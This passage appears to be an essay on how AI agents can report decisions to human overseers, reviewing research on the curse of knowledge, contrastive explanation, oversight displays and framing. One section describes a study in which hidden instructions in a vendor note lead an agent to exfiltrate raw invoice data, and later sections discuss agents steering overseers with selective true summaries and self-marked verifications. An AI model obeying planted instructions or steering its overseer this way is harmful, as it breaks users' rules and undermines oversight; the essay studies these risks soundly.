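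*v* · *z*(preferred, *t*) > *v* · *z*(worse, *t*)

They wanted *v* to have as few non-zero weights as possible so that it would capture a single idea. If the same weights also picked out AlphaZero's preferred continuation in other positions, they treated those positions as examples of the concept.

Many of the candidate concepts were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. For each one, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and checked whether it improved on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games, which left fewer than 20 in every 1,000 of the original candidates.

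Each grandmaster worked through puzzles on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
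|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmasters knew about provoking weaknesses and about queen sacrifices, but the combination surprised them.

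The study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's continuations. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. They think the second explanation is less likely because grandmasters search for unobvious ideas every day. The filters also selected concepts that another program could learn, so the results are weak evidence about whether people could learn the rest.

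The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples without ever seeing labels for them, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the ideas. An overseer could perhaps learn to recognize good proposals in the same way. But this requires many similar cases with known answers, and a city has very few past changes of disinfectant.

### Simplifying a machine's proof

Mathematicians write down what they learn from machines. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents faster algorithms for two famous problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, and many computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower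 those exponents. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the central algorithm while working on a question about cryptography. The session produced 16 million output tokens (about 12 million words) with no human input. Anthropic gave the result to the two researchers in September, and they worked to understand, simplify and extend it.

The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. An older method splits the multiplication into smaller and smaller pieces, like the branches of a tree, and does the actual multiplying at the tips. The new algorithm visits only the tips that contribute to the wanted entries. Most of the proof is spent showing that there are few enough of these tips.

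Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the proof largely by starting closer to what readers already knew. They replaced one of Claude's arguments with results familiar to specialists and avoided the technical language normally used for such algorithms. Before introducing the new idea, they explained the work from 1969 to 1982 that the proof builds on. They also gave up some precision by leaving out slightly faster but much more complicated algorithms.

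The two researchers had little to learn before they could follow Claude's algorithm. They had already tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success, and the algorithm used a formula for which the idea worked. Even so, making one result readable took two leading specialists and some help from Claude. Fortnow mentions that earlier that October, OpenAI had released 712 mathematics papers at once, and readers complained about how badly they were written.

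Sometimes a result is proved well before people understand it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) overturned another long-standing assumption about how hard a problem is, and a computer has checked the proof. Anthropic posted the paper on October 27 with a label that listed the level of human understanding as "some parts".

The grandmasters and the computer scientists were among the best in the world at their subjects, needed perhaps one new idea, and had time to study it. The duty manager lacks several ideas and has ten minutes, so it would be better to learn them before the agent asks. A morning spent on the chemistry of pipe scale would also help when the agent wants to change the water's acidity, add a corrosion inhibitor or draw from a new river, whereas a fact about one clinic helps with only one decision. But somebody would have to predict, months ahead, which concepts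 the agent's questions will depend on.

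## Why experts misjudge what a listener knows

To explain lead dioxide to the duty manager, the agent needs a fairly accurate idea of what the manager already knows. But people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it or will follow an argument that depends on it. Psychologists and economists call this the *curse of knowledge*. Even a speaker who understands the subject perfectly and wants to be clear can misjudge what the listener knows.

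The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's doctoral research at Stanford in 1990. Newton asked people to pick a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tap its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. Listeners named three of the 120 songs (2.5%), according to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*. The tappers had expected about 50%. A passage quoted on the blog *Things of Interest and Fascination* (2006) attributes the gap to the tappers hearing the tune, and even the words, in their heads when the listeners couldn't.

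The study was small (Gizmodo mentions about fifty students), and tapping is an extreme case because it removes the melody. The effect is often weaker in other tasks. In 2014 Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated a well-known experiment in which people predict where a character will look for a violin. They found a much smaller bias than the original study had.

### A market in other people's guesses

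The term "curse of knowledge" comes from *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989), which credits Robin Hogarth with suggesting it. Economists had reasons to doubt the psychologists' findings, since people might be more careful with money at stake, might learn from their mistakes, or might lose out to better judges in a market.

Camerer and colleagues had 51 business students read financial reports on eight real companies and predict each one's earnings per share for 1980. Two months later, two groups of nine students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They traded certificates that paid the first group's average prediction. The traders therefore had to estimate what people without the earnings figure would have guessed, and they lost money if the figure influenced them. The figure did influence them, and prices settled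 between the first group's predictions and the actual earnings.

The experimenters describe the bias with a simple formula:

guess about the novices' forecast = *w* × own forecast + (1 − *w*) × the novices' real forecast

If *w* is 0, the better-informed person ignores their extra knowledge, as they should. If *w* is 1, they assume that everyone shares it.

One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report said that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and should matter less in 1980. That remark stands out mainly because it explains the rise in earnings, which the first group hadn't seen. A trader who knew the 1980 figure might overlook this and assume that any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back.

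In the water example, suppose the agent puts the lead risk at 10%, but a draft of its report would leave the manager thinking the risk is 1%. With *w* at 0.5, the agent expects the manager to think it is 5.5%. A manager who thought that would choose the pipe test, so the agent sees no need to explain further. But the manager actually thinks the risk is 1% and therefore approves the switch.

Another 32 students made the same guesses without trading and earned a dollar each time they came close. Thirteen of them learned the right answer after every guess, and they were no less biased than the 19 who didn't. Trading did cut the bias by about half on average, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Less biased traders seemed to know they were less biased, and they made slightly more of the bids and offers. Experts have no such market to correct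 their guesses about what a duty manager will understand.

### Where the error comes from

A common explanation is *anchoring*, in which people start from their own view and adjust it for the listener, but stop too soon. If that's right, they should judge better when they rely less on what they know.

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, tested this with trivia questions. In the first of four experiments, 131 students went through 40 questions three times, each time answering, seeing the correct answer and estimating what share of other students would know it. Their own scores rose from 43% to 88%. Their average estimate of what others would know rose from 53% to 57%, when the true figure was 44%. They also got worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. The correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55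 to 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. The changes in their estimates were small, but they came from a few minutes of learning.

When you first try a question, your struggle is a reasonable clue to how hard others will find it. Once you know the answer, it comes quickly and you lose that clue. In the last experiment, with 352 students, one group answered each question just before estimating its difficulty for others, and the other group made all their estimates before answering. The second group relied less on their own knowledge, but their estimates matched the real difficulty no better (0.47 against 0.48). Tullis and Feder conclude that people misjudge which questions are hard mainly because they lack good evidence about novices, but leave open why people also overestimate novices' knowledge overall.

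With practice, experts also come to do many steps without noticing them, so they leave those steps out of their explanations. A corrosion chemist may go straight from "chloramine is a weaker oxidant" to "lead may come out of the pipes" without mentioning the minerals that link the two. The manager then has to make several inferences at once.

Experts also stop noticing that their jargon is jargon. In 1995 Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly taught people forgotten idioms, such as "the goose hangs high", giving some the real meaning and others the opposite. Both groups tended to think that a stranger would understand the phrase the way they had learned it. A chemist who has used the word "scale" for twenty years could easily forget that it makes most people think of a bathroom scale.

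### Instructions from experts and from beginners

In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long novices would need to learn some tasks on a cell phone, which few people owned then. One task, according to the training company OpenSesame, was saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert the predictors were, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds tried to correct this, for instance by making the experts aware of problems a novice might run into, but they resisted. People with moderate experience may predict best, because they know the task and still remember finding it hard.

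Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by Abstraction*, compared the instructions that experts and beginners gave novices for wiring an electronic circuit. Experts used more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices taught by beginners did better at the task and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But when the novices moved on to a different wiring task, those taught by experts did better, apparently because the abstract ideas carried over.

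The better kind of report therefore depends on what the overseer must do next. For one decision about chloramine, the beginner's version would be something like "the new chemical can dissolve a coating that keeps lead out of the water, and we can test for that in 90 days". A manager who will face other questions about the pipes would get more from the expert's version, which explains how water chemistry determines what the coating is made of. The circuit experiment doesn't show how to give someone both in ten minutes.

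### Warnings and feedback

Telling people about the curse of knowledge does little to reduce it. Tullis and Feder cite a 1996 experiment by Pohl and Hell in which explicit warnings had no effect, and a 2020 study by Damen and colleagues in which telling people to concentrate on the other person's perspective didn't help either. Jane Kennedy found in 1995 that rewards and penalties did not reduce the bias in accounting decisions. An agent instructed to "remember that the overseer is not a chemist" is getting a warning of this kind.

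Feedback from real novices seems more promising, and it should work if people mainly lack evidence about novices. It made no difference in the earnings experiment, which tested this directly, but only 13 students received it, and learning how far off they were about one company told them little about the next. Feedback does seem to help people predict how long their own tasks will take, at least when they get it often.

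Showing a draft to a novice is a different kind of feedback, because the writer no longer has to predict what the reader will understand. If the reader asks what an oxidant is, the writer can fix that sentence, even if they still misjudge what novices know in general.

### Language models as judges of difficulty

Most measurements so far suggest that language models are also subject to the curse of knowledge, even though their training text includes beginners' questions as well as experts' answers and they have no years of practice to forget.

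Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to judge the difficulty of more than 4,000 exam questions in medicine, English and mathematics. The true difficulty was known from real students' answers. The models saw the correct answers. Their difficulty rankings had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the real ones. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the newer and more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models also tended to underestimate the difficulty, and agreed with each other more than with the students' results. Tullis and Feder's students did better, at about 0.5, though they were judging trivia for people much like themselves.

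Li and colleagues also told the models to answer as a weak student would, which typically changed their scores by less than one percentage point. On the medical exam, at least nine in ten models correctly answered 70% of the questions that students found hardest.

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used recordings of ten students talking through chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1 to predict whether the individual student would get each of the 630 steps right. The students got 36% of the steps right.

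| What GPT-4.1 saw | Predicted success (as a probability) | Predicted success (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|
| The student's last remark | 69% | 42% |
| Also the problem, earlier answers and the tutor's feedback | 83% | 56% |

The model overestimated students even more when it had more context, which is a problem for an agent with a 2,000-page file. Asking for a yes or no made its average estimate much more accurate, but it could still barely tell which steps a student would get right. When Borchers and colleagues asked it to think aloud like a novice, it was far too fluent. After a student said only "Two atoms", it set out a step-by-step solution to the whole problem.

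Both studies used fairly simple prompts and models that are now at least a year old. Newer models are much better at the related skill of keeping a character from using facts it can't know. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes for game characters. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The character speaks no Spanish, but the model playing it can read what they say. Zhang measured how often the hidden fact turned up in the character's speech, after subtracting lucky guesses.

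Among 11 smaller models that anyone can download, the rate was 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear, even though most of these models answered correctly when asked what the character could perceive. GPT-6 Sol stayed at or below 1 point and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below about 5. A low rate can depend on something as minor as the format of the input. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed it.

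### Testing a report on a simulated reader

An agent has options that a human expert lacks. It can write fifty drafts in the time a chemist takes to write one, and test each on a simulated manager. Camerer's traders couldn't forget the earnings figure, but an agent can do something close to forgetting by giving a fresh copy of its model the draft without the file. In Zhang's experiments, this kind of filtering worked better than any instruction. When the downloadable models received only what the character could observe, the leak fell from 61 points to zero, and the characters still talked about what they were allowed to know.

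But a fresh copy of the model lacks only the file. It still has the chemistry from its training, so it will fill in steps 5 to 8 of the argument about lead and fail to detect that the draft skipped them. Withholding pages doesn't remove that knowledge, and Li's results suggest that telling the model to act ignorant doesn't either.

Suppose the simulated manager has a 99% chance of following each of the ten steps, rather than the 90% assumed earlier for a real reader. It will follow the whole argument 90% of the time rather than 35%, and the agent will conclude that the draft is fine. Comparing drafts doesn't solve this, because a reader who understands nearly everything gives nearly every draft a high score. The agent may then pick the shortest draft, since cutting the explanation seems to do no harm.

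A weaker model would sometimes get confused, but perhaps not where a person would. When Li and colleagues ranked the exam questions by how many models got them wrong, the correlation with their difficulty for students ranged from 0.13 in medicine to 0.39 in mathematics. Averaging a model's difficulty ratings over several imagined students, from weak to strong, helped somewhat, raising the correlation for GPT-5 from 0.34 to 0.47.

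The agent can't write every report for a complete beginner either. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), a study of tutoring for schools in Nepal, cites research showing that teaching methods that suit novices can be useless or even harmful for more advanced learners. The duty manager has seen pipe scale many times and would waste two of the ten minutes reading what it is.

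The manager's own past questions are probably better evidence than any of these simulations. If the manager once asked what "oxidize" meant in a report about rust, the agent should expect the manager to have trouble with step 5, even if its simulated readers follow it easily.

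## Choosing what a decision report says

Even if the agent knows exactly what the duty manager will understand, it still has to pick a few facts from 2,000 pages. People also have to pick a few facts whenever they explain something, and philosophers and psychologists have studied how they choose.

### Why this rather than that

A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but someone who asks why a fire started wants to hear about the spark. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people who ask such questions often mean "why did this happen *rather than* that?" What happened is the *fact*, and the alternative is the *foil*. There was just as much oxygen yesterday, when nothing burned, so oxygen doesn't explain why the fire started today rather than yesterday.

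The right explanation depends on the foil, which is the alternative that the outcome is compared with. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought can explain why the famine came this year rather than last year. But if another country had the same drought and no famine, the drought can't explain why India has one, though the Indian government's failure to store food might.

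In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Lipton proposed a rule called the *difference condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, you have to name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford didn't invite him too. Having good friends at Monash doesn't explain it, because he also had good friends at Oxford.

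*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other. Their explanations are selective as well as contrastive, usually giving one or two causes. In one experiment, a story about a fatal car crash involved more than 20 events and 30 causes in only a few paragraphs. Readers asked how the crash could have been avoided tended to pick whatever was unusual that day, such as the driver's choice of a scenic route home.

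People also prefer causes to statistics. A student who asks why they got 50% on an exam won't be happy with the answer that most students got about 50%. Similarly, a manager who reads only that the risk of lead is 10% will probably want to know where the lead would come from.

People often leave the foil unstated, which can make a true answer useless. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but it doesn't explain her choice if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, "lead is dangerous" in the water example is a reason both to test the pipes and to refuse the switch altogether, so it doesn't help a manager choose between them.

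A person who has to make a decision always has at least one alternative, which can serve as the foil. Some philosophers doubt that every question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people who are simply curious want the whole chain of causes.

### A procedure for writing the report

Lipton's rule is about events that have already happened, while an overseer is choosing between options. With reasons in place of causes, the rule suggests the following procedure:

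1. Identify the alternative the overseer has in mind, and any other options that are still open.
2. For each alternative, list the facts that make it better or worse than the recommended option.
3. Cut the facts that couldn't change the overseer's choice.
4. Add the strongest reason against the recommendation.
5. State what is unknown.

Suppose the agent recommends testing the pipes before switching from chlorine, and last month the manager asked why the switch was taking so long. The manager's foil, the alternative they have in mind, is then probably to switch now. But the manager can also reject the switch, so the foil could be keeping chlorine. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which covers explanations of a machine's plans, allows the foil to be any plan that fits the person's understanding of the situation.

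| Fact | Test first, or switch now? | Test first, or keep chlorine? |
|---|---|---|
| Chloramine cuts by-products by 40% | Little difference, apart from the delay | Favors testing |
| It has a 10% chance of releasing lead | Favors testing | Little difference, since the test would reveal it |
| The test takes 90 days and costs money | Favors switching now | Favors keeping chlorine |
| The dialysis clinic has no filter for chloramine | Little difference | Favors keeping chlorine |

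A report that compared testing with just one alternative, switching now, would leave out the clinic, because both options can end with chloramine in the water. But the clinic could determine the right choice, because for this manager it makes keeping chlorine better than testing and then switching.

A formal version of Lipton's rule makes the problem easy to see. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) translates the rule into a logic for describing categories, where it becomes

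explanation = J(P) △ H(Q)

J(P) is the set of reasons why P is true, H(Q) is the set of things that would have to be true for Q to hold, and △ keeps only what appears in exactly one of the two sets. This removes anything they share, such as the clinic in the comparison with switching now. The paper proposes two further requirements because the difference condition alone may not fully explain the contrast. A simpler remedy for a decision report is to compare the recommendation with every option still open.

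In step 3, the agent should start with the full list of facts and remove one at a time, checking after each cut whether the manager would still make the same choice. This is safer than judging each fact on its own, because the sentence about the test is useful only with the one about lead. The manager would refuse without the sentence about the test and approve the switch without the sentence about lead, so the agent puts both back. The agent is still only predicting what the manager would choose, though, and may be wrong for all the reasons that experts misjudge novices.

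Step 4 is necessary because step 3 tends to remove the arguments on the losing side. The agent has concluded that the cost of the test doesn't outweigh its benefits, so it predicts that leaving out the cost would change nothing. If the agent has misjudged what the manager cares about, the cost may be the fact the manager needs. The same goes for options the agent has ruled out, so the report should mention the most promising one and why the agent rejected it.

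The procedure might produce this report:

> The city could switch its disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine now, test the pipes first, or stay with chlorine. Testing first looks best. Chloramine would cut harmful by-products by 40%, but there is about a 10% chance that it would dissolve a coating inside the city's old lead pipes and put lead in people's tap water. That figure is an estimate, because nobody knows how much of the coating there is across the city. A 90-day test on sample pipes would show whether the coating dissolves here. A nearby city switched without trouble, but its pipes may never have had this coating. The best reason not to test is that the pipes will probably pass, and the city would then have paid for the test and lived with the by-products for another 90 days. A chemical called orthophosphate could protect the pipes instead, but the city has no equipment for adding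 it. Chloramine is also dangerous to dialysis patients unless their clinic filters it out, and the city's only clinic would need to install a filter before any switch.

This is about 180 words, which the manager can read in under a minute. The sentence about the nearby city answers an objection the manager is likely to have. Orthophosphate seems unworkable to the agent, but mentioning it lets the manager reply that a neighboring utility would lend the equipment, which leads to a better plan than the test.

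### When the report makes the wrong comparison

Now suppose the agent compares switching with doing nothing. It writes that chloramine would cut by-products by 40% but has a 10% chance of putting lead in the tap water, which would do far more harm. The comparison is true and complete, but it doesn't mention the test because neither option involves one. The manager refuses the switch and loses the 6 points that testing would have been worth.

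This mistake is easy to make when a request has only two buttons, approve and reject, because they imply that the alternative to the agent's plan is doing nothing. The agent's choice of foil can also steer the overseer, even unintentionally.

### Predicting what the reader would have chosen

An agent could ask the overseer which alternative they have in mind, or it could guess. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations built on such guesses with 628 people online in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Participants read about fictional characters and picked the best of seven kinds of exercise for each. One character, a 62-year-old retiree, wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, explaining that many people would choose resistance training but that pilates does more for flexibility.

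The researchers predicted the popular wrong answer with a model trained on choices that other people had made without help. Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone. The last five tasks measured how much they had learned:

| Help during the 14 middle tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% |
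| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% |
| Comparison with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| Comparison with the predicted answer | 47% |

The percentages are adjusted for how well people did at the start. Comparison with the predicted answer beat no help by 0.65 standard deviations and one-sided reasons by 0.35. Its advantage over comparison with a random alternative was only 0.26 and could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this advantage was small because even a random exercise was a fairly sensible choice in this task.

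Comparing the AI's choice with the participant's own answer did no better than comparing it with a prediction of that answer, although the real answer should be the perfect foil. Participants also liked the comparison with their own answer less and felt less competent, perhaps because the AI kept correcting them.

The contrast helped people learn, but it didn't improve their decisions while the AI was advising them. They chose correctly 56% of the time with the predicted comparison and 58% with one-sided reasons. When the AI was wrong, people in both groups followed it 58% of the time. This may be partly because, whenever the AI recommended a poor exercise, the experimenters compared it with an even worse one, which made the poor exercise look good. An agent that is honestly mistaken about the best option could make the same kind of comparison.

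An overseer who will face many similar decisions could benefit a lot from the learning. But the duty manager has one decision to make about chloramine and would benefit more from help in spotting a bad recommendation, which these explanations didn't provide.

### Evidence for every option, without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that contrastive explanation is mostly a way of persuading people to accept what the machine has already chosen. Such an explanation gives evidence for the recommendation and against everything else. Miller compares it to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what they think is right, even when they aren't confident, and then justifies it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only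 three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, works like Prudence. It presents the evidence for and against each option and lets the person choose, partly because people who see a recommendation tend to fixate on it. Miller recommends it for important, infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. The duty manager's decision is important and infrequent, but ten minutes leaves little time to explore.

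Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea in two experiments. People saw six facts about a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence with the prediction hidden. The last group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also with no prediction. The AI calculated the weight of each fact as

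weight = log [P(fact, if the price is in this range) / P(fact, if it isn't)]

A positive weight counts in favor of the price range, and a negative weight counts against it. If large houses are three times as common among high-priced homes as among the rest, large size counts in favor of a high price.

People who saw the evidence for all three prices made better decisions than either of the other groups. They followed the AI's mistakes less often than people who saw a recommendation, but they also missed its correct answers slightly more often. They paid more attention to the evidence on the screen than to their own background knowledge. That would be a drawback in the water example, where only the manager knows that a neighbor has equipment to lend.

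This approach takes more effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) warns that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. The approach also doesn't remove the agent's influence. The house prices came in three fixed ranges, but in most real decisions someone has to list the options, and a balanced account of switching and refusing would still leave out the test.

### Arranging the same facts around the consequence

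*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines what to show people when the danger lies in a combination of steps. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that it breaks the user's rule.

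Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests like this, 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's rules. The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four screens:

- The **ordinary prompt** described the next action briefly.
- The **detailed prompt** added the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient.
- The **full log** also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order of time.
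- The **consequence screen** contained the same facts as the full log, but arranged them around what the action would do.

In the invoice case, the consequence screen showed the user's rule word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it had a single statement that the file came from raw invoice data and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The statement linked to the logged steps behind it, which made it easier to check. The screen didn't show that sending the file broke the rule.

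| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With the consequence screen, people decided about five seconds faster, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. They found it about as demanding as the full log, and both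 much more demanding than the ordinary prompt.

The consequence screen seemed to help in long tasks. With 12 steps, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests using the consequence screen, compared with 20 of 60 using the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain. It might state the result without convincing the reader that the steps lead to it.

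The participants were unpaid volunteers, and half of their requests were unsafe, far more than most overseers would see. The statements they read were also correct. In practice, a separate monitor would have to produce them from a record of what the agent did, without relying on the agent's account. In a test on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and gave no verdict on six. An overseer might well approve the seven it missed, and nobody has tested whether people notice when such a statement is wrong.

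A monitor of this kind can trace a file back to its source because every copy leaves a record, but it couldn't do the same for chloramine, where the consequence is a prediction about chemistry that hasn't happened yet. The study still gives some support for writing "put lead in people's tap water" rather than describing the change in the pipes and leaving the manager to work out what it means.

### Faster checking and false confidence

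A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary record of text and screenshots, which they found long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The second study compared three kinds of summary. A list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did best, and a flowchart of the agent's process did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, even though the agent had made a mistake in one step.

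The final study added that list to the full record. The new display marked each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged some answers with the new display and some with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time to reject a wrong answer correctly | 271 s | 230 s |
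| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were 0.65 and 0.85 standard deviations, fairly large effects but very uncertain with so few people. The difference in accuracy was too small to mean much.

The green check marks may have caused some of the false confidence. They reflected the agent's own reasoning, so one appeared even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. Hossain's consequence screen, which drew on an independent record and gave no verdict, had the opposite effect on confidence. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to be wary of reports in which the agent marks its own claims as verified.

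Participants found the list of assumptions useful because it showed where the agent had made a choice on their behalf, such as picking the most common breed for a question about dogs. They also wanted to know what the agent hadn't looked at. One participant, who was trusting the agent to have searched thoroughly, said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Similarly, the duty manager could call the dialysis clinic to confirm that it has no filter, but the call wouldn't reveal whether the other 2,000 pages contain something just as important.

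## How a truthful summary can decide the answer

Suppose the duty manager in the water example has time for only one sentence about the risk. The agent could write either of these:

> There are nine chances in ten that the switch will give the city cleaner water and no lead problem.

> There is one chance in ten that the switch will put lead in people's homes.

Both sentences are true and describe the same odds, but a manager may well approve the switch after reading the first and refuse it after reading the second. The agent has to write something, so it can't avoid affecting the answer. *Steering* means influencing the overseer's choice by selecting or framing information. It can be accidental, and it can happen even when every statement is true.

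The argument that an honest agent will steer has four steps:

1. Many different truthful summaries fit in the available space.
2. The overseer would give different answers to different summaries.
3. A capable agent can predict which summary would lead to which answer.
4. So whatever rule picks the summary also picks the answer.

If the file contains forty facts worth mentioning and the report has room for six, the agent can choose from about 3.8 million selections, before it decides on the order or the wording. Most would make bad summaries, but many would be fair, meaning that a well-informed person with no stake in the answer would accept them.

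The second step holds only in some cases. In the water example it does, because the manager approves, refuses or tests depending on whether the report mentions the lead and the test. If the risk of lead were 80% instead of 10%, any fair summary would mention it, and the manager would refuse whether or not they knew about the test. The agent could then pick a fair summary at random without changing the decision. Many routine requests are probably like this. The message may also make little difference because the overseer already knows enough, like the engineer Bob, who knew the checkout service he was asked about. The argument therefore matters most when the decision is close or when the overseer would never think of the best option on their own.

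Agents are poor judges of what a novice will understand, but predicting a yes or no is probably easier, especially for an agent with a record of the manager's past answers. An agent doesn't need to predict the answer to determine it, though. One that picked six facts at random would do so too, without knowing which answer it had determined. An agent that can predict the answer doesn't have that excuse. If it foresees that one fair summary will get a yes and another will get a no, and it sends the first, it has more or less made the decision it was supposed to leave to the manager.

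### Survival and mortality

The two sentences about lead differ in framing, and people, including experts, respond to that difference. The choice between them wouldn't matter to a perfectly rational manager who knew the purpose of the switch, because that manager could work out either sentence from the other.

In the best-known medical demonstration, McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer (*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, 1982). They had to choose between surgery and radiation. One version of the figures gave the number of patients who survive:

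| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive just after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

The other version gave the number of deaths, with 10 of 100 patients dying during or just after surgery and none during radiation. In a 1986 discussion of the experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that 18% of people chose radiation after reading the survival figures and 44% after reading the mortality figures. A rise from no deaths to 10 seems more alarming than a drop from 100 survivors to 90. Patients, students and physicians all found surgery more attractive in the survival version.

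The wording changed the answers of about a quarter of the participants, so framing affects how likely a yes is but doesn't determine the answer. They were also only imagining that they were ill.

People also found surgery more attractive when they saw average life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each stage. An average is an ordinary, truthful way to shorten a table, but here it doesn't show that some patients die right away. An agent that condenses 2,000 pages makes hundreds of choices like this.

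### A prosecutor who never lies

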